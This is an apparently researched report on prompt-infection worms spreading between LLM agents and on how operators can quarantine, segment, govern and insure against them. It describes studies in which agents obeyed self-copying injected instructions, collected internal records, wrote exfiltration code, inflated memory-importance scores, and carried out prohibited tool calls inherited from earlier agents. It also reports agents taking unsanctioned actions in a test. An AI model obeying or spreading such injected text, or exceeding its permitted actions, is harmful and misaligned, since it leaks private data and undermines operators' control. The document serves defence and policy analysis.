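A prompt infection needs one instruction that overrides the agent's task and another that makes the agent copy the whole text into its output. The attack in *Prompt Infection* (Lee and Tiwari, 2024) also had separate instructions for each agent's role and a shared note that collected data as the text passed between agents. In one scenario, a web-reading agent picked up the text from the attacker's document, which no other agent opened. A database agent then added internal records to the note, and a coding agent wrote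 a program to send them to the attacker.

Lee and Tiwari tested chains of agents running on GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo. When agents saw only part of the earlier conversation, a self-copying injection succeeded about 20 per cent less often than when they all shared the full history. An injection that did not copy itself rarely got past the second agent under this restriction. A more capable model can be more dangerous once infected. GPT-4o carried out the attack more precisely than GPT-3.5 Turbo, which often garbled the copy or failed at the attacker's task.

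They also simulated a town in which 10 to 50 agents talked in random pairs, starting with one infected agent. The infection reached every agent in about 4.7 turns in a town of 10 and about 10.7 turns in a town of 50. Infecting five times as many agents took little more than twice as long because each newly infected agent started infecting others.

The infection survived only because it manipulated the agents' memory. Each agent recalled three memories at a time, chosen partly by an importance score that the model assigned. The infectious text included a request for the highest score, and GPT-4o gave it 10 out of 10. Without the request, the text scored 1.94 on average, and the infection died out after three turns.

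Morris II is a worm that spreads through email assistants that search a user's old messages before drafting a new one. The infectious email stays in the mailbox until a search retrieves it. The assistant then copies it into the draft, along with private information from other emails, and the recipient's assistant stores the email it receives. In *Here Comes The AI Worm*, Cohen, Bitton and Nassi (2024) tested this on 20 mailboxes of 100 emails each from the former energy company Enron. When the assistant retrieved 20 emails per draft, about one in five replies carried the worm onwards.

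Cohen and colleagues also passed the worm along chains of 20 mailboxes. It copied itself and leaked data in more than 90 per cent of cases up to the eleventh hop, and in 40 to 80 per cent by the twentieth. These figures cover only cases in which the assistant had retrieved the worm, so its chance of surviving the whole chain would be lower in practice.

The largest simulation used an image instead of text to infect agents. *Agent Smith* (Gu, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) paired up a million agents at random in each round. One agent in each pair sent an image from its album with a question, and the other stored the image. A specially altered image planted in one album infected nearly all the agents within 27 to 31 rounds. The paper's equations imply that infecting a billion agents would take only about 14 more rounds. All the agents ran on the same model, LLaVA-1.5, which made it easier for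 one image to work on all of them.

### Tests with newer models

Later work suggests that the problem has persisted. *Responsible Development of Offensive AI* (2025) repeated the Morris II attack on Falcon3, a model released in December 2024, and found that it still worked. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026) describes AgentHopper, a demonstration attack that spreads between coding assistants through code repositories, which also preserve the infection when no assistant is running.

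In another experiment, AgentWorm, one message caused a lasting infection that spread over several hops in an unmodified agent framework. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the worm needed to communicate with other agents and to write to configuration files that agents later reload. Sandboxing the agents broke the infection loop.

*Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026) measured how readily agents continue harmful work that another agent started. The Tencent researchers wrote 20 scenarios, such as issuing refunds and releasing software. In each, an earlier agent had inspected the task and prepared a prohibited tool call but had not run it. The next agent received this history and an instruction to continue. The table gives the percentage of scenarios in which the next agent carried out the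 prohibited action.

| Model | Legitimate task | Direct harmful request | Inherited harmful work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0 | 90 | 95 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 5 | 40 | 85 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 0 | 10 | 40 |
| GLM-5.3 | 0 | 20 | 55 |

A model labelled GPT-5.5, which the researchers accessed through a third party, carried out the action in 10 of 19 inherited cases and 4 of 19 direct requests. An agent's refusal of a harmful request therefore doesn't reliably predict how it will handle another agent's unfinished work.

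Each model attempted each scenario once per condition, so small differences mean little. The test also covered only one handoff and didn't require any agent to pass anything on, so it shows that recent models can be susceptible after exposure but doesn't measure how far an infection would spread among them.

The prepared tool call seems to matter a great deal. DeepSeek-V4-Flash caused harm in 85 per cent of tests when it received the complete history and in none when the history was cut short, although many of the shortened runs timed out or ended without a result. An operator who hands a quarantined agent's work to a replacement should at least remove any pending actions first.

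Reid and colleagues cite 506 injection attempts on Moltbook over 72 hours, about seven an hour. This is evidence that people try such attacks in public, outside the laboratory. The count does not show how many agents obeyed the text or passed it on, so it cannot be converted into an infection rate.

### How fast quarantine has to be

A simple model from epidemiology shows what quarantine has to achieve. Suppose an infected agent contacts *c* uninfected agents an hour and infects each with probability *p*. Infections clear naturally at a rate *g*, for example when the text drops out of an agent's memory, and the operator quarantines infected agents at a rate *q*. An infected agent then stays infectious for 1/(*g* + *q*) hours on average, so the average number of agents it infects is:

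*R* = *cp* / (*g* + *q*)

The outbreak can grow if *R* is above 1, because each infected agent then infects more than one other on average, and it dies out if *R* is below 1.

With *c* = 20 contacts an hour, *p* = 0.1 and *g* = 0.2 an hour, an infection lasts five hours on average without quarantine, and *R* = 2/0.2 = 10. To bring *R* below 1, *q* must exceed 1.8 an hour, so the operator has to isolate infected agents within about 33 minutes of infection, on average.

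| Average time to isolation | *R* | Average number infected from one case |
|---|---|---|
| No quarantine | 10 | Can grow until few uninfected agents remain |
| 60 minutes | 1.67 | Can grow until few uninfected agents remain |
| 30 minutes | 0.91 | 11 |
| 20 minutes | 0.63 | 2.7 |
| 10 minutes | 0.32 | 1.5 |

The last column includes the original case and equals 1/(1 − *R*) when *R* is below 1. Cutting the delay from 30 to 20 minutes prevents about three-quarters of the remaining infections.

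Speed is not enough if some infected agents escape detection. If the operator never detects a share *u* of them, those agents remain infectious until the infection clears naturally:

*R* = *cp* × [(1 − *u*)/(*g* + *q*) + *u*/*g*]

With *u* = 0.2, this becomes 2 + 1.6/(0.2 + *q*), so *R* is at least 2 even if the operator isolates every detected agent instantly. In this example, isolation cannot stop the outbreak at any speed unless the operator detects more than 90 per cent of infected agents.

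An operator who cannot detect that many has to reduce contacts or make each contact less infectious. With eight contacts an hour instead of 20, *R* would fall below 1 even if a fifth of infected agents went undetected, as long as the operator isolated the rest within 20 minutes on average.

The model makes several assumptions:

- Every agent is equally likely to contact every other. In practice, a marketplace's own agent may deal with thousands of others, so one infected hub can start a large outbreak even if *R* is low on average.
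- Almost all contacts are with uninfected agents. This is reasonable at the start of an outbreak, but later infections slow down because fewer uninfected agents remain.
- Each contact carries the same independent risk. If *p* = 0.1 instead means that one agent in ten always obeys the text and the others never do, the early growth is the same but the outbreak cannot reach more than a tenth of the population.
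- The rates stay constant. An attacker who rewrites the text to avoid detection lowers *q* during the outbreak.
- Quarantine stops all transmission at once, and the infection spreads only through contact between agents. A copy in a shared file breaks this assumption.

The spread of isolation times matters less. If isolation always took the same time, the limit would be about 32 minutes.

More detailed models use the same principle. Gu and colleagues found that an infection dies out if the chance of infecting a partner is no more than twice the recovery rate. This condition is equivalent to *R* ≤ 1, because only half the agents in their simulation can infect anyone in a given round. Wu, Ying and colleagues allow for populations that mix different AI models, each with its own susceptibility. They caution that operators have to measure contacts, onward transmission and recovery in the actual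 system, because *R* cannot be calculated from a benchmark that tests a single handoff.

### The quarantine procedure

Suppose monitoring flags the search agent's summary of the poisoned review after the purchasing agent has already received it. The operator would take seven steps:

1. Block the search agent's messages in both directions, and hold them instead of deleting them. The operator also stops it writing to shared files. Gulf News' *AI's kill switch* reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre advises operators to be ready to cut an agent's network access and its link to the infrastructure that runs its model, because stopping its own processes may not be enough.
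2. Revoke its credentials. This includes passwords and keys it could read in files, since it may have sent them elsewhere. Some services accept a token until it expires without checking whether the issuer has withdrawn it. If such tokens last an hour, revocation alone can miss the 33-minute limit, so the gateway must reject them too.
3. Stop the agents it started, and cancel its queued and scheduled actions. The delegation records show which agents to stop. Cancelling a task through A2A does not necessarily reach subcontractors, and a payment instruction that has left the agent has to be stopped at the bank.
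4. Preserve evidence before cleaning anything. Pausing the agent's machine keeps the text the model was working on, which may vanish if the machine shuts down. The saved copy still contains the infection, so any AI tool that analyses it should be unable to send messages or write to shared memory.
5. Trace its contacts. Investigators look forwards to everyone who received its output and backwards to where the infection entered. They repeat this for each contact that turns out to be infected.
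6. Clean its memory and any shared data it changed, starting with the original source. Otherwise a clean agent may read the infected source again.
7. Readmit it on probation, with new credentials, fewer permissions and closer monitoring. It regains its normal permissions in stages.

Software can carry out the first three steps within seconds, while the later ones may take people hours or days. Only the time until transmission stops counts towards the 33 minutes, so an operator should block messages without waiting for investigators to understand the attack.

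Tests of the graph detector G-Safeguard suggest that cutting links can work even without the rest of the procedure. But those tests ended after a few rounds of conversation and did not cover credentials, cleaning or readmission.

Isolating every contact of an infected agent quickly disrupts many healthy ones. At 20 contacts an hour, an agent that was infectious for three hours has 60 contacts and has infected about six of them, so isolating all 60 would stop about 54 healthy agents. The operator could instead use origin tags to hold only the messages that derive from the infected agent's output, and fully isolate a contact when further evidence appears.

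Probation has to last long enough for a dormant infection to reappear. If an infected assistant passes on the worm in one of every five emails, as in the Morris II tests, the chance that it writes 14 clean emails in a row is about 4 per cent. The emails also have to cover the subjects that trigger the infection. Cohen and colleagues found that an assistant searching Enron mailboxes retrieved a worm that began with a paragraph about Enron far more often than one that began with a general greeting. An assistant could therefore pass a long probation because nobody asked it about the triggering subject.

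### Why deleting an agent may not remove the infection

Suppose the operator deletes the search agent and starts a clean replacement, but the old agent's summary of the review is still in the team's shared memory. When the replacement looks for earlier research on servers, it finds the summary and follows the same instructions.

In the spread model, the shared memory behaves like an infected agent that nobody isolates. If 20 agents an hour read the summary and each has a 10 per cent chance of becoming infected, the summary causes an average of two new infections an hour for as long as it remains. Isolating those agents faster limits how many others they infect, but does not stop the summary from infecting more.

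*Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety* (2026) identifies this as one way a local failure becomes a system-wide one, because agents forward, summarise and store one another's messages. Dehghantanha lists places where an attack can persist, including an agent's memory, the search index over a company's documents, its working files and its access tokens. The experiments add code repositories and configuration files to the places an operator has to check.

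Searching for the exact infectious text will miss some copies, because models often reword what they read. Cohen and colleagues counted only exact copies as successful replication and noted that a modified version could behave the same way. Origin tags avoid this problem if every system that handled the text preserved them.

An operator without reliable tags can restore the shared memory from a backup made before the infection. This also removes legitimate work saved since then, and it fails if the infection is older than investigators think. The operator can reduce the loss by keeping the newer records in a separate store that agents cannot read and checking each one before returning it.

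*PropGuard* (2026) proposes a more selective repair. It identifies the agent where the contamination entered, cleans the affected part of that agent's state, and has the agent write a new response to the original task. The agents downstream then repeat their work using the clean response. The method treats the other agents' existing answers as suspect because the same contamination may have affected them.

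The operator can safely redo a shortlist of servers, but rerunning the purchasing agent's task could buy the hardware twice if the agent has already paid a supplier. The operator should therefore rerun only the steps that have no outside effects, and have a person resolve any orders, payments and messages already sent.

### Segmentation, message sharing and cures

Network segmentation divides agents into groups that cannot communicate freely, so an infection in one group has few routes to another. A company might separate agents that read public websites from those that make payments, and let only a short structured record pass between them. In IT Brew's *Why an AI 'kill switch' is complicated*, Brian Trzupek of the security company DigiCert recommends dividing agents into small local groups and giving each workload its own identity, so administrators can revoke its access separately.

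Agents that appear separate may still be able to exchange data. Wu, Ying and colleagues examined 14 public set-ups for running and testing agents. In a coding tool called mini-SWE-agent, each agent's programs ran in a container, an isolated environment, but two agents' containers shared a network by default, so a program in one could fetch text from the other. Disabling the receiving container's network blocked the transfer without stopping its local work. Another tool, Harbor, gave each session a separate network, and the same kind of request failed.

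These probes used ordinary programs without an AI model, so they tested whether a route existed, not whether an agent would find it. Separate networks also leave other routes open. In some set-ups, separate browser sessions connected to the same application and accounts, so one agent could leave text there for another to read.

Segmentation has to be almost complete to stop an outbreak by itself. Suppose agents work in groups of 50, with the contact and infection rates used above, and nobody quarantines them. If everyone in a group catches the infection once and 2 per cent of their contacts are with other groups, the group causes about ten infections elsewhere. To reduce that to fewer than one infection, fewer than one in 500 contacts would have to be with other groups. Incomplete segmentation can still slow the spread between groups, which gives the operator more time to isolate agents.

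Changing which agents see which messages is a milder form of separation. Lee and Tiwari measured the 20 per cent reduction when agents saw only part of the history, which is useful but far too small to stop an infection with an *R* of 10. Wu, Ying and colleagues cite research in which teams withstood faulty members better when agents challenged one another's answers or an inspector reviewed their messages. They also cite a study in which defences that reduced the spread of malicious instructions made agents worse at collaborating.

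Labelling messages can reduce the chance that each contact between agents spreads an infection. In Lee and Tiwari's test, telling agents which messages came from other agents lowered the attack success rate by only 5 per cent. Marking agents' text with special symbols, when used alone, still let through 76 per cent of attacks after the researchers adapted the attack to it. The two measures together stopped every attack. However, Lee and Tiwari wrote these attacks by hand and acknowledge that automatically generated ones might get through.

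A more unusual approach spreads a cure in the same way as the infection. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Cowpox*, designed one for the image attack in *Agent Smith*. It needs only a few defended agents:

1. A defended agent receives the infectious image, and a language model notices that its own answers have become harmful.
2. It creates a harmless image that the agents' memory search ranks slightly above the infectious one.
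3. It sends this image to other agents in ordinary conversations, and they store it.
4. Infected agents now retrieve the harmless image instead of the infectious one, stop spreading the infection and pass on the cure.

The infection eventually disappears if the cure converts infected agents faster than the infection converts cured ones. Wu, Zhang and colleagues proved this under simplifying assumptions, including that agents have unlimited chat histories and almost never recover naturally. They report that Cowpox also worked in simulations lasting 64 rounds and withstood attacks adapted to overcome it. Protection is temporary, because an agent loses it when the cure drops out of its album. All the simulated agents used the same model, so one cure could work on all of them.

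Spreading a cure means changing other agents' memories without asking their operators. Someone could use the same technique to spread an attack disguised as a cure, and even a well-meant cure can do damage. In 2003, the Welchia worm tried to remove the Blaster worm from infected computers and install the missing security update, but its traffic disrupted networks. A company that controls all its agents has little need for such a cure, because it can clean their memories directly. Cowpox is most useful when the defender has no direct access to the infected agents, but that is also when the defender is least likely to have permission to change them.

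### False accusations and appeals

Isolating every agent that triggers a single alert would isolate many uncompromised agents. Cohen and colleagues built a detector that looks for suspicious similarity between what a model reads and writes. It detected every worm in their main test and wrongly flagged 1.5 per cent of harmless cases. If such errors are independent, an uncompromised assistant that writes 100 emails a day has a 78 per cent chance of triggering at least one false alarm each day.

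The evidence needed should depend on the cost of being wrong. If isolating a healthy agent costs *C* and leaving an infected one connected costs *H*, isolation is worthwhile when the probability of infection exceeds:

*C* / (*C* + *H*)

Suppose isolating the search agent for an hour would cost $500 in delayed work if it were healthy, and leaving it connected would cost $9,500 if it were infected. The operator should then isolate it if the chance of infection is above 5 per cent. Most agents isolated at that threshold could be healthy, so isolation should be quick to reverse. Holding messages for ten minutes costs less than revoking every credential, so the operator can do it on weaker evidence.

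Competitors may also provoke false accusations. A supplier could send text that resembles an attack to a rival's agent, hoping the agent will quote it and trigger an alert. The operator can look for evidence that the agent obeyed the text, such as an unexpected tool call, before imposing more than a temporary hold.

Someone other than the person who ordered the quarantine needs to review an appeal. The reviewer should see the flagged messages and the actions that followed, and the agent's operator should learn enough about the evidence to respond to it. A temporary order could expire after a day unless the reviewer confirms it, so that an overloaded team does not leave an agent isolated indefinitely. The marketplace might still withhold exact detection thresholds, since an attacker could appeal just to discover them.

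Penalties should also wait until investigators know what happened. An infected agent's operator may be a victim of the attack, and operators that would lose a deposit or a good rating by reporting an infection have a reason to stay silent. Their silence raises the share of infections that go undetected, and faster isolation cannot make up for that. A marketplace could waive penalties for operators that report promptly and penalise those that conceal an infection.

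### Agents that others depend on

Isolating an agent can interrupt services that customers need, as IT Brew notes in its discussion of kill switches. If wrongly stopping a hospital's purchasing agent would cost $50,000, the formula above would require an 84 per cent probability of infection before isolating it. The hospital might then leave a probably infected agent running for hours.

It is better to prepare beforehand so that isolating an agent causes less disruption. The hospital could keep a standby agent with separate credentials and a memory that the main agent cannot change. If the standby runs on a different model, text that compromises one agent is less likely to compromise the other. Ordinary software could also place repeat orders for fixed products from approved suppliers without reading any messages from other agents.

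People may need to take over if neither option is safe. Eurasia Review's *How We Will Know We Have Lost Control Of AI*, an opinion article about defence systems, argues that organisations should show that they can continue essential functions without the AI. The hospital would need current supplier lists, telephone numbers and staff authorised to place orders. The manual procedure will fail if the only up-to-date list is in the infected agent's memory.

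### Stand-down drills

A stand-down drill tests whether agents stop working and lose access when someone orders a shutdown. Homeland Security News Wire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* argues that organisations must run these drills with agents working as a team, because tests of individual agents can miss what they do together. A drill also measures how long isolation takes, which is an input to the spread model.

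Tsipursky, in *Broadband's AI Safety Test Must Start With a Failed Stop Command*, describes a practical version for network operators. Adapted to the purchase, it would work as follows:

1. Staff give the purchasing agent several harmless simulated jobs. These include a message to a supplier, a queued order and a task for the search agent.
2. Halfway through, they withdraw its permission without warning the team that operates it.
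3. They check independently whether the message and the order stopped, the credentials no longer work, and the search agent's task ended.
4. They compare the logs with what happened, and record the time of the last action by any agent.

The independent check is essential because a control panel may show only that it sent the stop command. An agent working through another service might never receive it and could keep placing orders.

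A drill can also test detection by planting harmless markers in some agents' memories, but a small test gives limited reassurance. If the security team finds all 30 marked agents, the true share it misses could still be as high as 9.5 per cent, at the 95 per cent confidence level. In the earlier example, quarantine cannot work at all if that share reaches 10 per cent. Real infections may also be harder to find than the markers.

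There is little public evidence on how quickly organisations can isolate agents. In August 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported that agents had taken unsanctioned actions on the internet in 10 of 122 runs of a cyber test. According to Eurasia Review, the institute detected unusual data transfers on 28 July, ended the runs and isolated the machines within an hour. This contained the agents, but the same response time would have been too slow for the infection in the example. The cases differ, however, because the institute's agents were not infecting one another and it controlled all the machines.

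Businesses may be less prepared. IT Brew's *How to catch and kill a rogue agent* reports a survey in which nine in ten IT leaders said they could find rogue agents, but only 26 per cent thought they could measure the effects within minutes. The survey came from WanAware, which sells monitoring software, and recorded what respondents believed they could do without testing whether they could. Dehghantanha proposes time to containment as a standard measure of agent security, which would let organisations compare results from drills.

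Official guidance now covers part of this work. On 16 October 2026, three US agencies published voluntary practices for organisations that train and evaluate highly capable agents. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reports that the practices include setting shutdown policies and preserving models and their environments for investigation. Before restarting agents, operators should confirm that monitoring, logging, network restrictions and shutdown mechanisms work.

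The practices also recommend drills, but they focus on agents that exceed their limits without anyone instructing them to. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that actions caused by a prompt injection count as instructed, so they fall outside the agencies' definition of a control incident. An organisation that practises only for control incidents could learn to stop an agent that exceeds its limits without testing whether it can trace an infection, clean a shared memory or keep a replacement agent from being infected too.

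## Who can operate the safeguards across organisations

A company can quarantine its own agents but not a supplier's. Suppose an attacker takes over a hardware supplier's sales agent, which sends quotes containing a prompt infection to purchasing agents at three firms. Who can respond depends on the governance tier, meaning how much common authority covers the agents.

### One compromised agent in three tiers

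| Tier | Who can see the infection | Who may stop it | Who pays for a mistaken stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singular | A central team with access to every log | The same team | The owner of all the agents |
| Federated | Each firm sees its own quote, and the marketplace sees all three | The marketplace can suspend the supplier's agent, and each firm can block it | Whoever the marketplace's terms make responsible |
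| Open | Each firm sees only its own quote | Each firm can block the agent, but only the supplier or a company it depends on can shut it down | Whoever suffers the loss, unless a contract or court shifts it |

In the singular case, one group owns the supplier and all three firms, and a central team runs their agents. The team can search every log for the quote and quarantine all four agents. It may still stop agents too readily if the resulting lost sales don't count against its budget.

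On a federated marketplace, the firm that first notices the infection can isolate its own agent but cannot read the other firms' logs. The marketplace can match the three quotes and suspend the supplier's agent, but the firms control their purchasing agents' memories and would have to clean those themselves. A full response therefore needs all five organisations.

In an open environment, nobody can connect the three quotes. A few companies that serve the supplier could still cut it off, such as its cloud host, AI model provider or payment company. Payment companies are starting to get some of the information they would need. Reid and colleagues report that Mastercard's Agent Pay, launched in Australia in January 2026, lets the merchant, the merchant's bank and the card issuer each recognise that an agent made a purchase. But recognising an agent does not show whether it is infected. If a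 supplier runs a freely available model on its own machines, there is also no model provider that could stop it.

Whoever stops the agent may have to defend the decision in court. Reid and colleagues note that it is unclear what legal cover an operator would have for triggering a halt across platforms. The marketing company e360 Insight, for example, sued Spamhaus, a non-profit that publishes lists of suspected spammers, for listing it. In 2006, after Spamhaus stopped contesting the case, a US court awarded e360 $11.7 million. Appeals took until 2011 to reduce the award to $3.

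### What a shared agreement has to settle

A marketplace can settle most of these questions before an incident. The rules below are illustrative.

| Question | Possible rule |
|---|---|
| Log access | A firm that receives a suspicious message can obtain the sender's records of that message, but not of its other negotiations |
| Incident notice | An automatic alert goes at once to everyone who recently dealt with the suspect agent, and a fuller account follows within a day |
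| Authority to suspend | The marketplace can hold an agent's messages for an hour, and a longer suspension needs approval from a second person |
| Appeal | An independent arbitrator decides within a day, using agreed standards of evidence |
| Liability | The agreement divides the costs of infections and of mistaken suspensions |

Firms have to send alerts quickly. In the earlier infection example, operators had about 33 minutes on average to isolate an infected agent, so an alert held for a lawyer's approval would probably arrive too late. Firms may hesitate to send early alerts that could later count against them, so the agreement can state that an alert is not an admission of fault.

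Even the word "suspended" needs a definition. The marketplace might mean that the supplier's agent can send no new quotes, while a firm assumes that its open orders are cancelled too. Reid and colleagues suggest a shared vocabulary for such terms and that each participant sign the records of its own agents' actions. A signature commits the participant to its account, though it does not prove that an action happened. If the supplier's signed record contradicts a firm's, the arbitrator knows that at least one is wrong.

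Liability affects how readily the marketplace suspends an agent. As in the quarantine example, suspension is worthwhile when the probability of infection exceeds *C*/(*C* + *H*), where *C* is the cost of a mistaken suspension and *H* is the cost of leaving an infected agent connected. If *C* is $20,000 and *H* is $380,000, counting everyone's losses, the right threshold is 5 per cent.

The marketplace may use a different threshold because it bears only some of these costs. If a mistaken suspension costs it $1,000 in fees and an infection costs it $4,000 in lost business, it will wait until the probability reaches 20 per cent. Making it pay the full $380,000 for infections, but nothing extra for mistaken suspensions, would lower its threshold to about 0.3 per cent, so it would suspend agents on the slightest suspicion. If it bears the same share *k* of both costs, the share cancels out:

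*kC* / (*kC* + *kH*) = *C* / (*C* + *H*)

For example, an agreement could make the marketplace responsible for a tenth of each cost. Both costs are hard to measure in practice, but the calculation shows why liability for only one kind of mistake distorts the decision.

### What shared infrastructure has to enforce

A compromised agent will not follow an agreement, so software has to enforce any rule that must take effect before damage occurs.

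Once the marketplace revokes the supplier's credential, every gateway has to reject it. If gateways cannot check with a central service, credentials have to expire quickly. A credential that lasts an hour remains usable for 30 minutes on average after revocation, and one that lasts a day remains usable for 12 hours. Shorter lifetimes make agents more dependent on the issuer. If credentials last ten minutes, an issuer outage longer than that would lock out every agent. Reid and colleagues add that frequent reissuing does not suit long-running agents.

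The infrastructure can also delay binding commitments. Before an order takes effect, both agents confirm its terms in a structured record, and their principals have a set period to cancel. If that period lasts an hour and the alert arrives within it, the three firms can cancel any orders the infected quotes caused. Urgent orders would need an exception.

The marketplace should also restrict its members' agents to monitored channels and keep logs that no single participant can alter unnoticed. These measures require compatible software. Reid and colleagues warn that agents from different vendors may be unable to use the same infrastructure if the vendors adopt different standards.

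Software can hold a deposit, but deciding who forfeits it takes judgement. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that an independent AI overseer decide whether an agent acted maliciously or negligently, and acknowledge that AI judges need protection from manipulation. A human arbitrator is safer when large sums are at stake, and has time to decide because the deposit is already locked.

### Why firms may underprovide safeguards

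Suppose the supplier could check its agent's outgoing messages for $40,000 a year, which would cut the annual chance of an outbreak from 10 to 2 per cent. An outbreak costs $1 million in total, of which the supplier bears $200,000.

The check prevents $80,000 of expected losses a year, twice its cost. But only $16,000 of that benefit goes to the supplier, so buying the check would leave it $24,000 worse off. In general, if a check costs *c* and reduces the probability of a loss *L* by *d*, a supplier that bears a share *s* of the loss gains from the check only when:

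*s* × *d* × *L* > *c*

Here the supplier would have to bear more than half the loss before the check paid for itself.

Checks also slow agents down. Tomašev and colleagues warn that safer agents may lose business to agents that skip the checks. If buyers cannot tell which suppliers run checks, they have no reason to pay more for those that do.

Weak security at one firm can also reduce the value of security at another, as Kunreuther and Heal showed in *Interdependent Security* (2003). Suppose a firm can spend $40,000 to remove a 10 per cent chance of a direct attack that would cost it $450,000. That protection is worth $45,000. But if there is also an independent 20 per cent chance that an infection from a trading partner causes the same loss, the protection is worth only $36,000, because it makes no difference when the firm would have suffered the loss anyway. The firm is then better off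 not buying it.

Some failures benefit the firms whose agents cause them. When sellers' agents learn to keep prices high, the sellers profit at their customers' expense. Reid and colleagues cite a study of German petrol stations in which margins rose by roughly 36 per cent in markets with two or three competitors after those competitors adopted pricing algorithms. The algorithms did not use language models, but sellers with AI agents would have the same reason not to look for collusion.

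Organisations will not necessarily underprovide safeguards. For example, a supplier that depends on one large customer has a strong reason to pay for the check, because it may lose most of its business after an outbreak.

### Testing the remedies

To change the supplier's decision in this example, a remedy has to make the check worth at least another $24,000 a year to it.

**Certification** could do this if buyers paid more for certified agents, as Tomašev and colleagues propose. But careless certification can make buyers trust the wrong companies. In *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* (2009), Benjamin Edelman found that websites certified by TRUSTe were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as uncertified ones. He attributed this to lax checks, which attracted sites that needed to look trustworthy.

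A certifier's honesty can depend on who chooses and pays it. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues studied pollution audits of factories in India. Under the usual system, factories chose and paid their auditors, who systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit. When the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and checked some of their work, the auditors reported more truthfully and the factories polluted less. A marketplace could fund agent audits in the same way. It would also have to test agents together, because individually certified agents can still form an unsafe population.

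**Insurance** works only if the supplier is liable for its customers' losses, since otherwise it has little to insure. If the supplier is fully liable, an insurer could cut its premium by up to $80,000 for running the check, which would easily justify the check's cost. Insurance against ordinary cyberattacks has been less effective than this suggests. Woods and Moore, in *Does Insurance Have a Future in Governing Cybersecurity?* (2020), found that insurers rarely required basic security procedures and offered discounts that gave little incentive to invest in security.

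Losses are also harder to insure when agents share a model. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 suppliers, each with a 1 per cent annual chance of a $1 million loss. If the losses are independent, the insurer can expect to pay about $10 million a year and will rarely pay more than $20 million. If one flaw would affect all 1,000 suppliers at once, the average is the same, but the insurer pays $1 billion in about one year in 100 and nothing in the others.

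**Platform entry rules** are effective when suppliers need the platform. A supplier that would lose $500,000 in annual profit by leaving the marketplace will pay for the $40,000 check. The rules also apply to every member at once. However, a marketplace earns more when more suppliers join, so it may set weak rules, and strict ones may drive suppliers to a competitor. Fixed costs also take a larger share of a small business's revenue. The check would take 8 per cent of the revenue of a supplier with $500,000 in sales, but 0.04 per cent for one with $100 million.

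**Legal duties** can reach suppliers that avoid strict marketplaces. A law could make the supplier liable for more than half the loss, or require the check directly. If inspectors caught 5 per cent of violators each year, the fine would have to exceed $480,000 to make compliance worthwhile. But liability is hard to assign when many reasonable actions combine to cause harm and no single one is decisive. Tomašev and colleagues point to corporate law as a model for groups of agents, because it can hold a company liable as a single entity. That model is harder to apply to four independent firms with no common assets. Courts could let victims recover their full loss from any responsible firm, which would then seek contributions from the others, but the richest firm might end up paying the most careless firm's share.

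Liability seems the most important of these remedies, because it also gives firms a reason to buy insurance and insurers a reason to demand sound certification. Entry rules are quicker to introduce and can cover a marketplace while the law develops.

### The case for and against a central authority

A central authority could revoke the supplier's credential once and stop it from trading with any of the three firms, or with others nobody had thought to warn. It could also detect patterns that no single firm can see and prevent an expelled agent from joining another marketplace.

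The same reach makes its mistakes more damaging. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to computers running its software. The company withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but Microsoft estimated that it had affected 8.5 million Windows machines, and many needed manual repair. A mistaken order to stop every agent could spread just as quickly.

An authority that also competes with its members can use safety rules to exclude them. Amazon's block on Muse, for example, may protect customers, but it may also protect Amazon's own AI shopping tools, and outsiders may struggle to tell which was the reason. A central authority that reads every negotiation could also misuse what it learns.

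Tomašev and colleagues would give several independent bodies the power to investigate and intervene. To apply this, one organisation could issue identities, another could order suspensions and a third could hear appeals. An attacker who took control of the first could still create false agents but could not dismiss complaints about them. The extra approvals would slow the response, so one organisation should be able to impose a short hold on its own.

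### Decentralised alternatives

| Arrangement | How it stops the supplier's agent | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Shared blocklist | Each firm decides whether to follow the list | Firms that ignore it stay exposed |
| Several identity registries | Each registry withdraws its own credential | The agent may keep a credential from another registry |
| Joint vote | A set number of operators must approve a halt | Operators may respond too slowly or all make the same mistake |
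| Sector platform | A platform for one industry suspends the agent | The agent can still operate in other industries |

Independent organisations can act together without a central order, as browser makers did in 2011. Browsers rely on certificate authorities, companies that confirm a website's identity. That year, an attacker obtained more than 500 fraudulent certificates from the Dutch authority DigiNotar. The major browser makers each stopped trusting DigiNotar, which went bankrupt that September. This worked partly because a few browser makers served nearly all users, but agent ecosystems have no comparable group.

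Website certificates became widespread after Let's Encrypt began issuing them automatically and for free. Reid and colleagues find no equivalent for agent identities, and no single party with both the standing and the funding to create one. They expect core infrastructure to be cheaper to build now than after agents operate at scale.

Joint voting can reduce mistaken halts without making the system depend on one operator. Suppose five operators share the power to halt agents and three must agree. If each would wrongly approve 5 per cent of halts, and their errors are independent, at least three would do so about 0.12 per cent of the time. If each has a 90 per cent chance of being available within ten minutes, at least three will be available 99.1 per cent of the time. These advantages shrink if all five rely on the same detector or cloud provider.

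Votes should belong to verified organisations, because anyone can create more agents. Reid and colleagues cite security researchers who linked more than 1.5 million agents on Moltbook to only around 17,000 people, about 88 each on average.

Sector platforms are a compromise between having a single authority and having none. The Japanese news site Mynavi News reports that the Mitsubishi Research Institute proposed them on 13 October 2026 for trade between companies' agents. Each platform would provide services such as credential management, assessment of agents' abilities and compliance with the industry's laws and customs. The institute considers manufacturing supply chains a promising place to start because the companies already have trading relationships and digital systems. Such a platform would suit the hardware supplier and its customers, although a dominant manufacturer could still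 use it to exclude rivals.

A marketplace could sensibly let each operator impose short, local holds but require a joint vote for a wider halt. Shared blocklists are more realistic in open environments because they do not require anyone to accept a common authority.

### What laws, codes and standards require

Several laws already apply to parts of the supplier case, although they were not designed for populations of interacting agents. The table lists selected binding rules in the EU and the United States as of December 2026.

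| Law | Who it applies to | What it does | Limit in this case |
|---|---|---|---|
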